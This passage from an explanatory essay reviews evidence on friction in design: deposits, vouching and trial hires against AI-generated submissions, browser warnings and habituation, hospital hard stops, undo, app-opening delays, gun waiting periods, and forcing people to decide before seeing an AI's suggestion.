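Code contributions caused similar trouble. In January 2026 the drawing-software project tldraw began automatically closing code changes proposed by outsiders. Its maintainers explained that many AI-written changes were formally correct but misunderstood the project, and that their senders rarely followed up. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. It said that language models had made such papers fast and easy to write.

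### What can replace the effort

Rules against AI-written text are hard to enforce. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl began by making reporters disclose any use of AI, but it got honest answers only in the first few cases. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped somewhat, but one target said it had ruined their professional life, ITPro reports.

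A fee restores a cost that AI can't remove. Readers of Hackaday's *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) suggested a deposit that maintainers would refund for a good report. This meets Spence's condition well, because the deposit costs more, on average, to people whose reports are more likely to be wrong. If p is the chance that a report is valid, B the reward and D the deposit, then a reporter who cares only about the money and has spent almost no time will submit when:

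p·B > (1 − p)·D

Curl paid an average of about $1,100 per vulnerability, so a $20 deposit would deter only people who thought their chance of earning a reward was below about 2%. Deterring everyone below 15% would take a deposit of about $190. Because 15% was the average success rate in curl's better years, a deposit that large would also have put off many honest reporters, an objection one Hackaday reader raised too. Now that curl pays no reward, an honest volunteer who paid any deposit could lose money but not gain any.

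A fee can also target volume. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a joint AI conference, charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors had another submission. A newcomer with a single paper therefore pays nothing, unless a co-author has submitted something else. The fee does little to deter someone from submitting one bad paper, and $100 is easier for a well-funded laboratory to pay than for a student. Quotas avoid that inequality by setting the same limit for everyone, as the computer vision conference CVPR did in 2025 with a limit of 25 papers per author. But a limit that high affects only the most prolific authors, and a quota fails, as curl's bans did, on a site where people can freely open new accounts.

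Vouching makes a known person answer for an unknown one. In early 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people whom trusted members have approved. He argued that the effort of understanding a project's code had once filtered out most poor contributions and that AI had removed this filter. A member's approval is harder to generate than text, at least if members risk some of their own standing by giving it. The drawback is that a capable stranger with no contacts has to persuade someone to vouch for them before showing any work. A project could check how serious this is by comparing how many first-time contributors it gains and keeps before and after it requires vouching.

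A live test replaces the written signal with a sample of the work. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial hires, which let an employer learn about ability on the job. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would bring back at least one round of in-person interviews. A live test usually takes the employer's time as well as the applicant's, so a client with 60 applications can't test everybody and still needs a way to choose a shortlist. It can also exclude people who can't travel or who perform badly under observation. For bug reports, a program that reproduces the fault is a test that takes less effort, since a maintainer can run it. Anthropic's 45 reports came with such programs, but someone still had to decide whether each fault was a security problem, and Stenberg considers current AI weak at that.

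### Who the old effort kept out

The effort of writing a proposal selected partly for fluency in English as well as for ability at the job. A good programmer who writes English slowly has to spend longer on the same proposal than a mediocre one who writes it fluently. People who object to restoring that effort can argue that AI has removed an unfair obstacle.

The evidence on hiring gives this view some support, though less than one might expect. Better prose alone seems to have helped applicants little. Before ChatGPT, clients on Freelancer.com paid more for tailored applications, but not detectably more for those that met general criteria, which included clear English. *Labor market signals* (2026), based on two field experiments with cover letters, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most. These applicants received no more interview invitations, because the improvement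 was mainly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters.

But tailoring a proposal also takes longer in a second language. The model behind Galdin and Silbert's simulation infers ability partly from effort, so it may class a skilled programmer who finds proposals tiring to write as less able. Some of the additional hires from the bottom fifth could then be better at the work than at applying for it. Effort is linked to five-star ratings, which suggests that the model does capture something about the work, although those ratings exist only for people whom clients hired.

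The case for accepting AI's help is stronger for bug reports, because maintainers can check the claim itself and the writer's ability matters much less. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the advice to disregard AI-assisted reports, which he finds too wordy but usually accurate. If curl's maintainers accepted only reports written without AI, they would have fewer to read but would leave some real vulnerabilities unfixed.

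## Warnings and confirmation steps as signs of high stakes

The argument for using friction to signal high stakes is that people judge how serious an action is partly by how much procedure surrounds it, so more procedure makes them more careful. If a bank requires two signatures and a phone call before it releases a large payment, customers may infer that a mistake would be expensive. The designer often knows something that the user doesn't, such as that a deletion is permanent, and can use the extra step to warn the user while they can still stop.

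Most studies of warnings count how many people turn back, because that is easy to record. The count leaves out a customer who rereads the account number before sending the payment, and it includes people who turned back despite having a good reason to go ahead.

### What the sign depends on

A heavy step conveys that an action is serious only under certain conditions:

- The step is rare. If people meet it all day, it can't mark any one action as unusual.
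- It is proportionate to the harm. If closing a window and erasing a disk require the same confirmation, the user can't tell from the step which one is dangerous.
- It is specific about the consequence. Effort alone may suggest that something matters, but a line such as "This deletes 412 photos from all your devices" gives the user something to compare with what they intended.
- It is usually right. People who have dismissed twenty false alarms without any ill effect have good reason to dismiss the next one.

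A confirmation step is a more reliable sign of high stakes when fewer harmless actions require it. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 actions on a system are serious. If the designer puts a heavy confirmation step on those 10 and on 10 harmless ones, a user who meets the step is facing a serious action half the time. If a more cautious designer puts it on 190 harmless actions instead of 10, the user is facing a serious one only 5% of the time. The extra steps protect against no additional danger, and they weaken the signal on the 10 serious actions. A designer who adds warnings one at a time may not notice this, because each looks reasonable by itself.

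### Whether effort changes judgements

The argument also assumes that effort affects how people judge things. In *The effort heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) told people that a poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on a poem, then asked them to judge it. Another experiment used paintings that had supposedly taken 4 or 26 hours. People rated the same work more highly when they believed it had taken longer. Kruger and colleagues concluded that people use effort as a rough guide to quality.

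When Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated these experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, they found the effect again with the paintings but not with the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave a mixed result. One possible reason is that each participant in the original painting experiment judged two paintings and was given a different number of hours for each, while each reader of the poem was given only one figure and had nothing to compare it with. If so, a heavy confirmation step should stand out most in a system where the other steps are light.

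People also draw different conclusions from effort depending on what they already believe. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, reminded some participants of the idea that good art takes effort and others of the idea that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from high effort. Likewise, someone who faces a long confirmation procedure may conclude that the action is dangerous, or only that the software is badly designed.

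In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a slower site to one that returned identical results instantly, as long as the slower site showed the work it was doing. Buell and Norton attribute this to a feeling of reciprocity towards a service that seems to be making an effort for the customer. A confirmation box gives users no such reason to reciprocate, because they do the work themselves.

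These experiments show that the effort behind someone else's work can change how people judge its quality, although less reliably than Kruger and colleagues first suggested. None tests whether a more laborious step makes people think their own action is riskier. Research on warnings is closer to that question.

### What people do at browser warnings

Web browsers show a full-page warning when a site may be dangerous, but users can usually continue anyway. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how often people did this, using about 25 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing in Firefox and Chrome. Malware warnings are for sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings are for sites set up to trick people into giving away passwords or other details. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't verify that it has a secure connection to the right site.

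| Warning | Went ahead in Firefox | Clicks needed in Firefox | Went ahead in Chrome | Clicks needed in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 1 | 23.2% | 2 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 1 | 18.0% | 2 |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 3 | 70.2% | 1 |

In Akhawe and Felt's data, most people turned back at five of the six warnings. Many security researchers had believed that users ignore warnings, partly because most participants in laboratory studies clicked through them. In one of those studies, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

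In both browsers, people continued past certificate warnings far more often than past malware or phishing warnings. This fits the condition that a warning should usually be right. The list of malware and phishing sites that both browsers used was almost never wrong, but certificate warnings often appear because a harmless site has set up its certificate badly. Earlier research found such false warnings at 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used secure connections. Accuracy may not be the only reason for the difference, because the warnings also differed in wording and in the harm they described.

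The number of clicks had less effect than designers expected. Chrome's designers had added a second click to the malware and phishing warnings as a strong deterrent, yet Chrome users went ahead more often than Firefox users, who needed only one. Certificate warnings seem to show the opposite, but the two browsers' figures for these are hard to compare. Chrome blocked access to some important sites with certificate errors, such as PayPal, so its figure leaves out cases where people might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers.

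Firefox also saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. If a user turned back at one site's certificate warning but visited another site nine times despite its warning, Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through, a click-through rate of 50%. For the same behaviour, Chrome would record ten warnings and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%.

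In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned Chrome users to different certificate warnings. With the standard Chrome warning, 67.9% of users continued past it, compared with 56.1% for a close copy of Firefox's warning. The copy required two clicks to continue, but the second click can't explain the lower rate, because 98% of those who made the first click also made the second.

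Pictures that suggested danger or authority did little. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's warning left the click-through rate at 68.9%, and a picture of a criminal lowered it only to 66.5%. Felt and colleagues had ruled out the picture, the second click and the colour scheme as causes, so they suspected that Firefox's wording, layout or choice of default button made the difference. They estimated that the design of the whole Firefox warning, including a final dialog they didn't copy, accounted for between a third and half of the gap between the browsers.

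These results are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that more procedure produces more care. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that another click hardly matters after they have decided to go ahead. But a click takes very little effort, and they acknowledge that a more difficult step might deter people. About 15% of those who reached Firefox's final dialog, which contained technical details about the error, turned back. It isn't clear how much of that was due to the details and how much to the interruption.

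There is some evidence that specific warnings help. Chrome described the error in the main text of its warning, and the share of people who went ahead ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for one from an untrusted issuer. Firefox left the error type to the final dialog, where 80% to 88% of people confirmed for every type of error. However, Firefox's figures cover only people who had already clicked twice and so had mostly made up their minds. Designers still can't rely on people to look for an explanation, since users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button at only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

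### How habituation develops

Even an accurate, well-worded warning tends to lose its effect with repetition. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains this habituation with a theory from neuroscience. The brain forms a memory of a warning when a person first sees it, and automatically compares similar warnings with that memory. If they match, the brain responds less, and the person relies on the memory instead of examining the warning. Each repetition strengthens the memory, so the person looks less and less.

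People who have stopped noticing a warning can start paying attention again if it looks different, because it no longer matches their memory of it. Time away from the warning also helps because the memory fades, though not completely overnight.

Habituation is different from learning that a warning is unreliable. A person can reasonably decide to ignore a warning after many false alarms, but habituation happens without a decision and affects accurate warnings too. The theory also implies that habituation to a common warning will carry over to a rare and serious one that looks like it. Someone who has dismissed a hundred grey boxes about software updates may dismiss the grey box about a failing disk before reading it.

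Brain scans show that the decline begins quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Participants fixed their gaze on each image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and about 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to offset the decline. Participants saw 160 warnings a day, far more than people normally see, and did so lying in a scanner, so the study is better evidence of how habituation works than of how fast it happens in daily life.

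For a more realistic test, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. Some were alarming, such as permission to delete the user's photos or charge purchases to their credit card. The researchers told participants not to install those apps and used a quiz to check that they knew which permissions to avoid. Participants believed that the store was independent of the researchers and that the apps might be harmful.

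The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps with alarming permissions. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing appearance.

Some of the decline may have occurred because the students grew bored with the task, or noticed that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. But those causes applied to both groups, and the researchers had assigned students to them at random, so the 21-point difference probably came from the appearance of the warnings. Three weeks is too short to know whether people would eventually get used to varying warnings as well.

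Akhawe and Felt's timings from ordinary browsing also suggest habituation. The most common certificate error in Chrome was the one people clicked through fastest and most often. Across all certificate warnings, 47% of people who clicked through had decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. This is weaker evidence of habituation, because the common error may occur on sites where people expect it. An expired certificate, by contrast, often appears on a site that worked normally the week before, so the warning may surprise people into looking.

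Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, but showing it less often deals with the cause. The Chrome team took this approach when it planned a new warning for public sites that don't use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), warning people before every unencrypted page could have interrupted about one page load in 50. The team decided not to repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly. It also excluded private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, where an attacker would need to be on the same network.

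In a trial with a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and even a user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. The team announced that it would turn the warning on for everyone by default in October 2026. The warning is rare, as it must be for people to notice it, but the announcement includes no data on how many people turned back. Permission prompts for AI agents are harder to keep this rare.

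### Hospital alerts and the hard stop

Hospital software checks a doctor's drug orders against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem. Doctors can override most alerts, sometimes after giving a reason. In a 2020 systematic review of 23 studies, Tahmina Nasrin Poly and colleagues found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

A high override rate doesn't by itself mean that doctors are careless, because it counts doctors who considered the alert along with those who never read it. In the same review, the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. For example, a doctor may know about an interaction and already plan to monitor the patient with blood tests. The alert is then correct about the interaction, but the order doesn't need to change. Frequent alerts of this kind can train doctors to dismiss the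 few that should change their decisions.

A hospital can instead use a hard stop, a step that blocks the action until a condition is met. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop in a randomised trial published in 2010, with 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together with warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause serious bleeding.

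The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with about 14% of equivalent orders in the control group. The hard stop therefore changed prescribing far more than one could reasonably expect an ordinary alert to. In a companion trial on warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, Strom's group found that an alert requiring an active response did no better than a standard commercial one. That fits the browser evidence, where people who had decided to go ahead made the extra click.

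The researchers nevertheless ended the hard-stop trial early because it had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The board responsible for protecting participants considered these delays unacceptable. A patient with a serious infection may need that antibiotic, and a patient at risk of a clot may need warfarin, even if the combination is dangerous for most people.

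The hard-stop group had 194 alerts, and the difference between the groups implies roughly 85 additional changes to orders, or about 21 for each of the four harmful delays. If a delay did as much harm as a serious bleed, the block prevented as much harm as it caused only if at least one in 21 of those orders would otherwise have led to a bleed. The trial measured orders, so it can't show whether that was the case.

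A hard stop can block an order even if the doctor ignores the message, so its success isn't evidence that people respond to signs of high stakes. Because it doesn't depend on the doctor's attention, it is much less vulnerable to habituation, but it transfers the judgement from the doctor to whoever wrote the rule. A hospital therefore needs a rule that is almost always right and a fast way to make exceptions, such as a pharmacist who can release the drug at any hour.

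### Deleting a file with a confirmation or an undo

Deleting a file is a simple case for comparing designs. The system can show an "Are you sure?" box, require the user to type the file's name, or delete the file at once and let the user restore it.

An "Are you sure?" box requires the same response every time, so users become strongly habituated to it. After enough deletions, they click "Yes" automatically, even when they have selected the wrong file. The box still helps someone who pressed the delete key by accident and didn't expect a question. It helps more if it names the file and appears only for unusual deletions, such as those that remove a whole folder.

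Typing the file's name is harder to do out of habit because the name is different each time. As on GitHub, this step checks whether the user has chosen the right file, but not whether they still need it. Even that check is weak if the name appears beside the box, because the user may copy it without comparing it with the file they have in mind.

Undo lets the user correct a mistake after seeing the result. The designer Aza Raskin argued for this in a 2007 article, *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo*, because people confirm out of habit and often realise their mistake only afterwards. Undo also works for a wider range of mistakes, including a change of mind the next day.

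Undo usually takes less of the user's time than a confirmation step, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a user deletes 1,000 files over a year, 10 of them by mistake. A confirmation box takes 2 seconds per deletion, or about 33 minutes over the year, and stops one mistake once the user is used to it. Typing the file's name to confirm takes 10 seconds per deletion, or nearly three hours, and stops five. With undo, the user notices eight of the mistakes in time and spends 30 seconds restoring each file, or four minutes in total.

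| Design | Time spent in the year | Mistakes corrected, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" box | 33 minutes | 1 |
| Typing the name | 2 hours 47 minutes | 5 |
| Undo | 4 minutes | 8 |

The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is more general. People spend time on a confirmation at every deletion but on undo only after a mistake, so undo is best for frequent actions that are seldom wrong. When someone does something only once a year, ten seconds of typing is trivial, and they have less opportunity to become habituated to the confirmation.

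Undo works only if the system can restore what was there before, the user notices the mistake in time, and no serious harm happens in the meantime. A deleted file in a recycle bin usually meets these conditions. A published password doesn't, because someone may already have copied it, and neither does a payment that the recipient has withdrawn. Undo can also conflict with the purpose of an action, as when someone erases medical records before selling a laptop and wants them to be unrecoverable.

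A designer can sometimes create an undo by delaying an action's effect. An email program can hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "Send", so the user can still cancel it. That is enough time to notice a missing attachment, but seldom enough to regret an angry message. A delay before final deletion can also help when software issues the delete command.

Removing confirmations for actions that users can undo also makes the remaining confirmations more informative. Deleting a file that the user can restore in one click is low-stakes, and the lack of a warning accurately signals that. The designer can then require users to type a name only when they empty the recycle bin or erase a backup, and state beside the text box exactly what they will lose.

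## Delays that give people time to reconsider

Someone who sends an angry email may not regret it until the next morning, long after the few seconds in which they could have cancelled it. The argument for longer delays has three premises: people make some choices in a temporary state, such as anger, craving or despair; the delay outlasts that state; and people would stand by the choice they make afterwards.

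A delay may not help if the person isn't acting on impulse, if the wait is too short, or if the calmer choice is worse. Someone who has planned a purchase for months isn't acting on a passing mood. A six-second delay may be long enough to interrupt the habit of tapping an icon, but not to get over a quarrel. A person who finally finds the courage to report a bullying manager may lose it if made to wait overnight.

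When a delay changes what people do, the impulse may have faded without any thought, the person may have used the time to reflect, or they may have given up because waiting is tedious. In the last case the delay works as an ordeal, which also deters busy people who have good reasons to go ahead. Counting how many people turn back doesn't separate these effects, but varying what happens during the delay can help. If reflection matters, asking a good question during the wait should have an effect beyond that of the wait alone. If tedium matters, fewer people should give up when they can do something else while they wait.

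### A pause before opening an app

The phone app one sec interrupts people when they try to open an app they want to use less, such as Instagram. By default, it shows an animation for six seconds and then lets them continue or turn back. In a 2023 paper, David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks. The users turned back in 36% of their attempts, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. The researchers put the total fall in actual openings at 57%. These users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, so some might have done so without it.

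The same paper describes an online experiment with 500 people that tested the parts of the pause separately, using social media video clips. The option to turn back reduced the number of clips people watched the most. The wait also reduced it, but a message encouraging people to deliberate had no effect. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from offering people an easy way to turn back while they are paying attention, though they may still have reflected without the message.

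Riedel developed one sec, which lists Grüning as its lead scientist, so a trial by a public authority is useful. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) tested the app on 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17, who had averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. After two weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly gave each teenager one of three interventions for four weeks. One group had to wait six seconds every time they opened a social media app. Another had to enter how long they planned to stay, and received reminders if they stayed longer. A third had to answer questions about why they were opening the social media app and how they felt, but only every fifth time they opened it.

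| Group | Time on social media | Number of sessions | Average session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | −36% | −59% | +40% |
| Planning | −31% | −38% | +27% |

The group that answered questions hardly changed its use, which makes it less likely that the season, or being in a study, caused the large falls in the other groups. This doesn't show that waiting works better than reflection, because the questions appeared much less often.

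The teenagers' average session may have been longer only because the pause eliminated short checks, even if they stayed no longer once they got in. Suppose someone opens an app ten times a day, for six one-minute checks and four six-minute visits. If a pause eliminates the checks and changes nothing else, the average session doubles from three minutes to six. The number of sessions falls by 60%, but total time falls by only 20%, so total time is a better measure of success than the number of openings.

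The teenagers reported no change in their satisfaction with social media or their sense of connection to others, which suggests they didn't miss the time they gave up. However, their reported well-being didn't improve.

### Whether the pause wears off

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed records from 1,039 existing users of one sec, covering 13.4 weeks on average. These users turned back in 33% of their attempts overall. Over time, they made fewer attempts and turned back in a smaller share of them, with the steepest declines at the start.

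The falling share could be a sign of habituation. One user said the wait had become just something to get through before opening Instagram. But others said they now opened apps only when they had a reason to, so they had no cause to turn back.

A hypothetical example shows how these explanations differ. Suppose someone tries to open an app 20 times a day, 8 of them out of habit, and the pause makes them turn back those 8 times, or in 40% of attempts. If the habit weakens until only 3 of the habitual attempts remain, the share falls to 20%, even though the pause still stops all 3. If the person instead gets used to the pause and turns back in only 4 of 20 attempts, the share is also 20%. But the person opens the app 12 times a day in the first case and 16 in the second, so a designer who wants to know whether a pause still works should look at how often people actually open the app.

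Haliburton and colleagues recruited participants through a banner inside the one sec app, so their data leave out people who had already deleted it. The long-run effect on everyone who tries the app is probably weaker than the one they measured.

### A prompt before an offensive reply

Twitter tested a prompt that interrupted users without making them wait. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomised trial with 219,052 users who had each written at least one reply that Twitter's software classed as offensive. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. Half of the users saw a screen that displayed the reply before it was posted and let them send, edit or delete it. The software was usually right, since human reviewers considered 95% of a sample of the flagged replies toxic.

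Users sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Only 37 of 100 sampled revisions were less offensive than the original, while 23 were largely unchanged, 18 merely disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and 3 were worse. The prompt therefore stopped or softened about 17% of the replies it interrupted.

Across all their activity, users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, with no significant change in their total number of replies. One reason for the smaller effect is that Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day. Over the six weeks, the average user received about two prompts but sent nearly six offensive replies, so most of those replies went out without a prompt.

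In the prompted group, 12.9% fewer users than in the control group wrote five or more replies that qualified for a prompt, so some of the effect seems to have come before users reached the prompt. Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and a smaller share each time after that.

Katsaros and colleagues found that users later deleted about 18 tweets each, both in the group given the prompt and in the control group. Fewer deletions in the prompted group might have suggested that the prompt prevented posts people would regret. But the lack of a difference is only weak evidence against it, because the prompt led users to edit or cancel only about 0.6 replies each, and the trial could not reliably have detected so small a change in deletions. The researchers also acknowledge that someone responding to abuse may see the prompt as an obstacle to defending themselves. Such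 a person might still endorse their angry reply the next day.

### Waiting periods for handguns

A delay is more useful when an action is deadly and can't be undone. Some American states make people wait between buying a gun and taking it home. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, in January 2024 six states and the District of Columbia had waiting periods for all firearms, and four more states had them for certain types. Waits ranged from 3 to 14 days.

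A waiting period for gun purchases may save a buyer's life if a suicidal crisis passes during the wait. It could save lives even if some people turned to another method, because other methods are less often fatal. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* puts the share of attempts that end in death at about 90% with a firearm, compared with 53% for hanging.

In 2017, Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated the effect of waiting periods for gun purchases by comparing states before and after they changed their laws. They used this method because strict states tend to have fewer guns already, which would make a comparison with lenient states misleading. They found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 7% to 11%, or 22 to 35 deaths a year in the average state, and also reported a fall in gun homicides. *Achieving health equity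 in US suicides* cites the same percentage range for gun suicides.

Later estimates are less favourable. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effects of gun laws from the fifth year after they take effect. It finds that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 2% (95% interval from 9% fewer to 6% more) and gun homicides by 1% (13% fewer to 14% more). These results are compatible with no effect, but also with the lower end of the range that Luca and his co-authors found for suicides. The same analysis estimates a 5% fall in total gun deaths. Nearly all gun deaths are suicides or homicides, so the total can't fall by a larger percentage than both, and the mismatch shows how imprecise the separate estimates are.

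The evidence that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives is stronger for suicide than for homicide. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" that they reduce gun suicides. Even if homicides fall, the reason may not be that buyers reconsidered, because the wait also gives police time to check whether the customer is buying for someone barred from owning a gun. Similarly, a wait may prevent a suicide because the buyer finds it tedious and gives up. But it cannot help someone in a crisis who already has a gun at home.

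### Waiting before choosing money or food

Experiments on everyday choices can more clearly separate the effect of reflection from a delay's other effects. Suppose someone learns on Monday that on Tuesday they can choose between a small payment that day and a larger one a week later. The small payment is still available immediately when they choose, so the wait hasn't removed the temptation. They also have to choose one of the payments, so they can't avoid the decision by giving up.

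Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested waiting periods between learning about the options and choosing one. In several experiments, including a field study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people made substantially less short-sighted choices after a wait. The wait had a larger effect than having people plan their choices for a future period. The effect of waiting is hard to explain with standard economic models of impatience, in which the timing of the rewards matters but the time since a person learned about them does not. Reflection is a natural explanation, although the excitement of first hearing about the money may also have faded.

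*Behavioral Food Subsidies* (Brownback, Imas and Kuhn, 2025) tested a waiting period with low-income shoppers who received subsidies for healthy food. Some shoppers could choose their subsidy and also had to wait before the shopping trip, to prompt them to think about what to buy. The two changes together raised spending on healthy food by 61% compared with the subsidy alone, and by 199% compared with no subsidy, according to a summary of the paper from the research programme Evidence for Action. At those rates, a shopper who spends $10 on healthy food without a subsidy would spend about $18.60 with the ordinary subsidy and $29.90 with both changes. The 61% doesn't measure the effect of waiting alone, because it includes the effect of letting people choose their subsidy.

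Cooling-off laws put the delay after the purchase instead. In the European Union, for example, people who buy goods online can usually withdraw within 14 days. This spares customers who are sure of their choice from waiting, but those who change their minds must act to cancel, whereas under a waiting period the purchase doesn't happen unless they come back to complete it. A cooling-off right is therefore weaker protection against impulse buying, and it can't help with an act whose harm is immediate.

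### Removing a natural stopping point

Designers can also remove a moment for reconsideration. Viewers once had to choose to start the next episode, but with autoplay it starts by itself and they have to act to stop it. Similarly, an endless social media feed has no last page where a user might stop scrolling.

In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that turning autoplay off significantly reduced daily viewing and average session length among 76 American Netflix users. Restoring a stopping point between episodes therefore changed behaviour without a compulsory wait or message. Participants were divided on whether autoplay did more harm than good. Someone who has already decided to watch three episodes may reasonably prefer to leave it on.

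*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a paper on the Danish trial, describes the interventions as reintroducing decision points at the moment of access. But a pause before a visit does little for someone who is already scrolling. The teenagers who had to plan their visits also received reminders when they stayed longer than intended, which gave them a decision point during the session. Their sessions lengthened less than those of the waiting group, though this could also be because they gave up fewer short visits.

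Another approach lets people choose when to use a tempting feature. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes SwitchTube, which lets YouTube users switch between a mode that shows recommendations and one that hides them. Someone who came to watch a repair video can hide the recommendations and still turn them back on later that evening.

### People who had already decided

A delay also holds up people who have nothing to reconsider. In Haliburton and colleagues' data, users went ahead in 67% of their attempts, and many presumably had a good reason. One user chose not to apply the delay to Snapchat because they often needed to open it quickly to take a snapshot. Waiting six seconds is a minor inconvenience for most people, but waiting several days could be dangerous for someone who wants a gun because an abusive former partner is threatening them.

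Delays can also cause resentment. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) argues that telling people to stop using their phones when they could have stopped on their own may threaten their sense of autonomy and provoke them to resist. It proposes defining problematic use as use that people want to stop but can't. A tool based on this definition would not interrupt someone happily watching a film, but it would have to detect whether that person wanted to stop.

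Letting people choose their own delays, as one sec's users do, largely answers the complaint about autonomy, but it may not reach the people who need help most. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* found that about half of the customers of two grocery delivery programmes accepted an offer to commit to the choices they had made in advance, but those who tended to change their choices at the last minute were less likely to accept. People can also abandon a delay they chose themselves. About 27% of the users in Haliburton and colleagues' study stopped using one sec for at least two days at some point, and attempts to open the restricted apps rose just before these breaks.

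A compulsory delay also applies to people who would never have chosen one. Like a typed confirmation, it is easier to defend for rare and serious acts, such as buying a gun, than for things people do all day. Even for a rare act, people in urgent situations still need a quick exception, as the patients in the hospital trial did.

*Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) tested whether people treat a delay as a milder alternative to a ban, which is how supporters often present it. Members of the public could set rules for others who faced a risky decision. They could cap the risk and, in one version, also require a wait. The rule-makers added the waiting period to the cap instead of replacing the cap with it. A legislature that adopts a delay may likewise keep its existing restrictions, so people who had already decided can face both.

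The length of a delay also matters. *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) gave 100 people different amounts of time to reflect before they wrote short comments in an online debate. It found an optimal time, and extra time most helped people who would otherwise have taken less. A designer who only wants to interrupt a habit can start with a delay of a few seconds and an easy way to turn back, then keep a longer delay only if it leads more people to change their minds without later regretting it.

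## Effort before accepting an AI's answer

A delay gives people time to think, but they may use it for something else. This is a problem when an AI model has already produced a fluent answer, because people can accept it without thinking. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that one could have recognised as wrong. The remedy in this section is to make people do some of the thinking before they can see or use the answer.

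In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report that explaining an AI's answers has done little to stop people accepting bad ones. They argue that checking every explanation is tiring, so people form a general opinion of the AI and follow it or not on that basis. Some people even take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. They therefore borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine. This is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person reason, such as a checklist or a request to rule out another diagnosis.

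### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it. The AI identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals and missed it in the rest.

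Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. For others, one forcing design made them decide before seeing it and then let them revise; a second showed it only on request; and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, agreement with the wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

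These figures overstate how often people were wrong because they relied on the AI. People without AI found the right ingredient in only 49% of the same questions, so some of those who followed the AI would have been wrong anyway.

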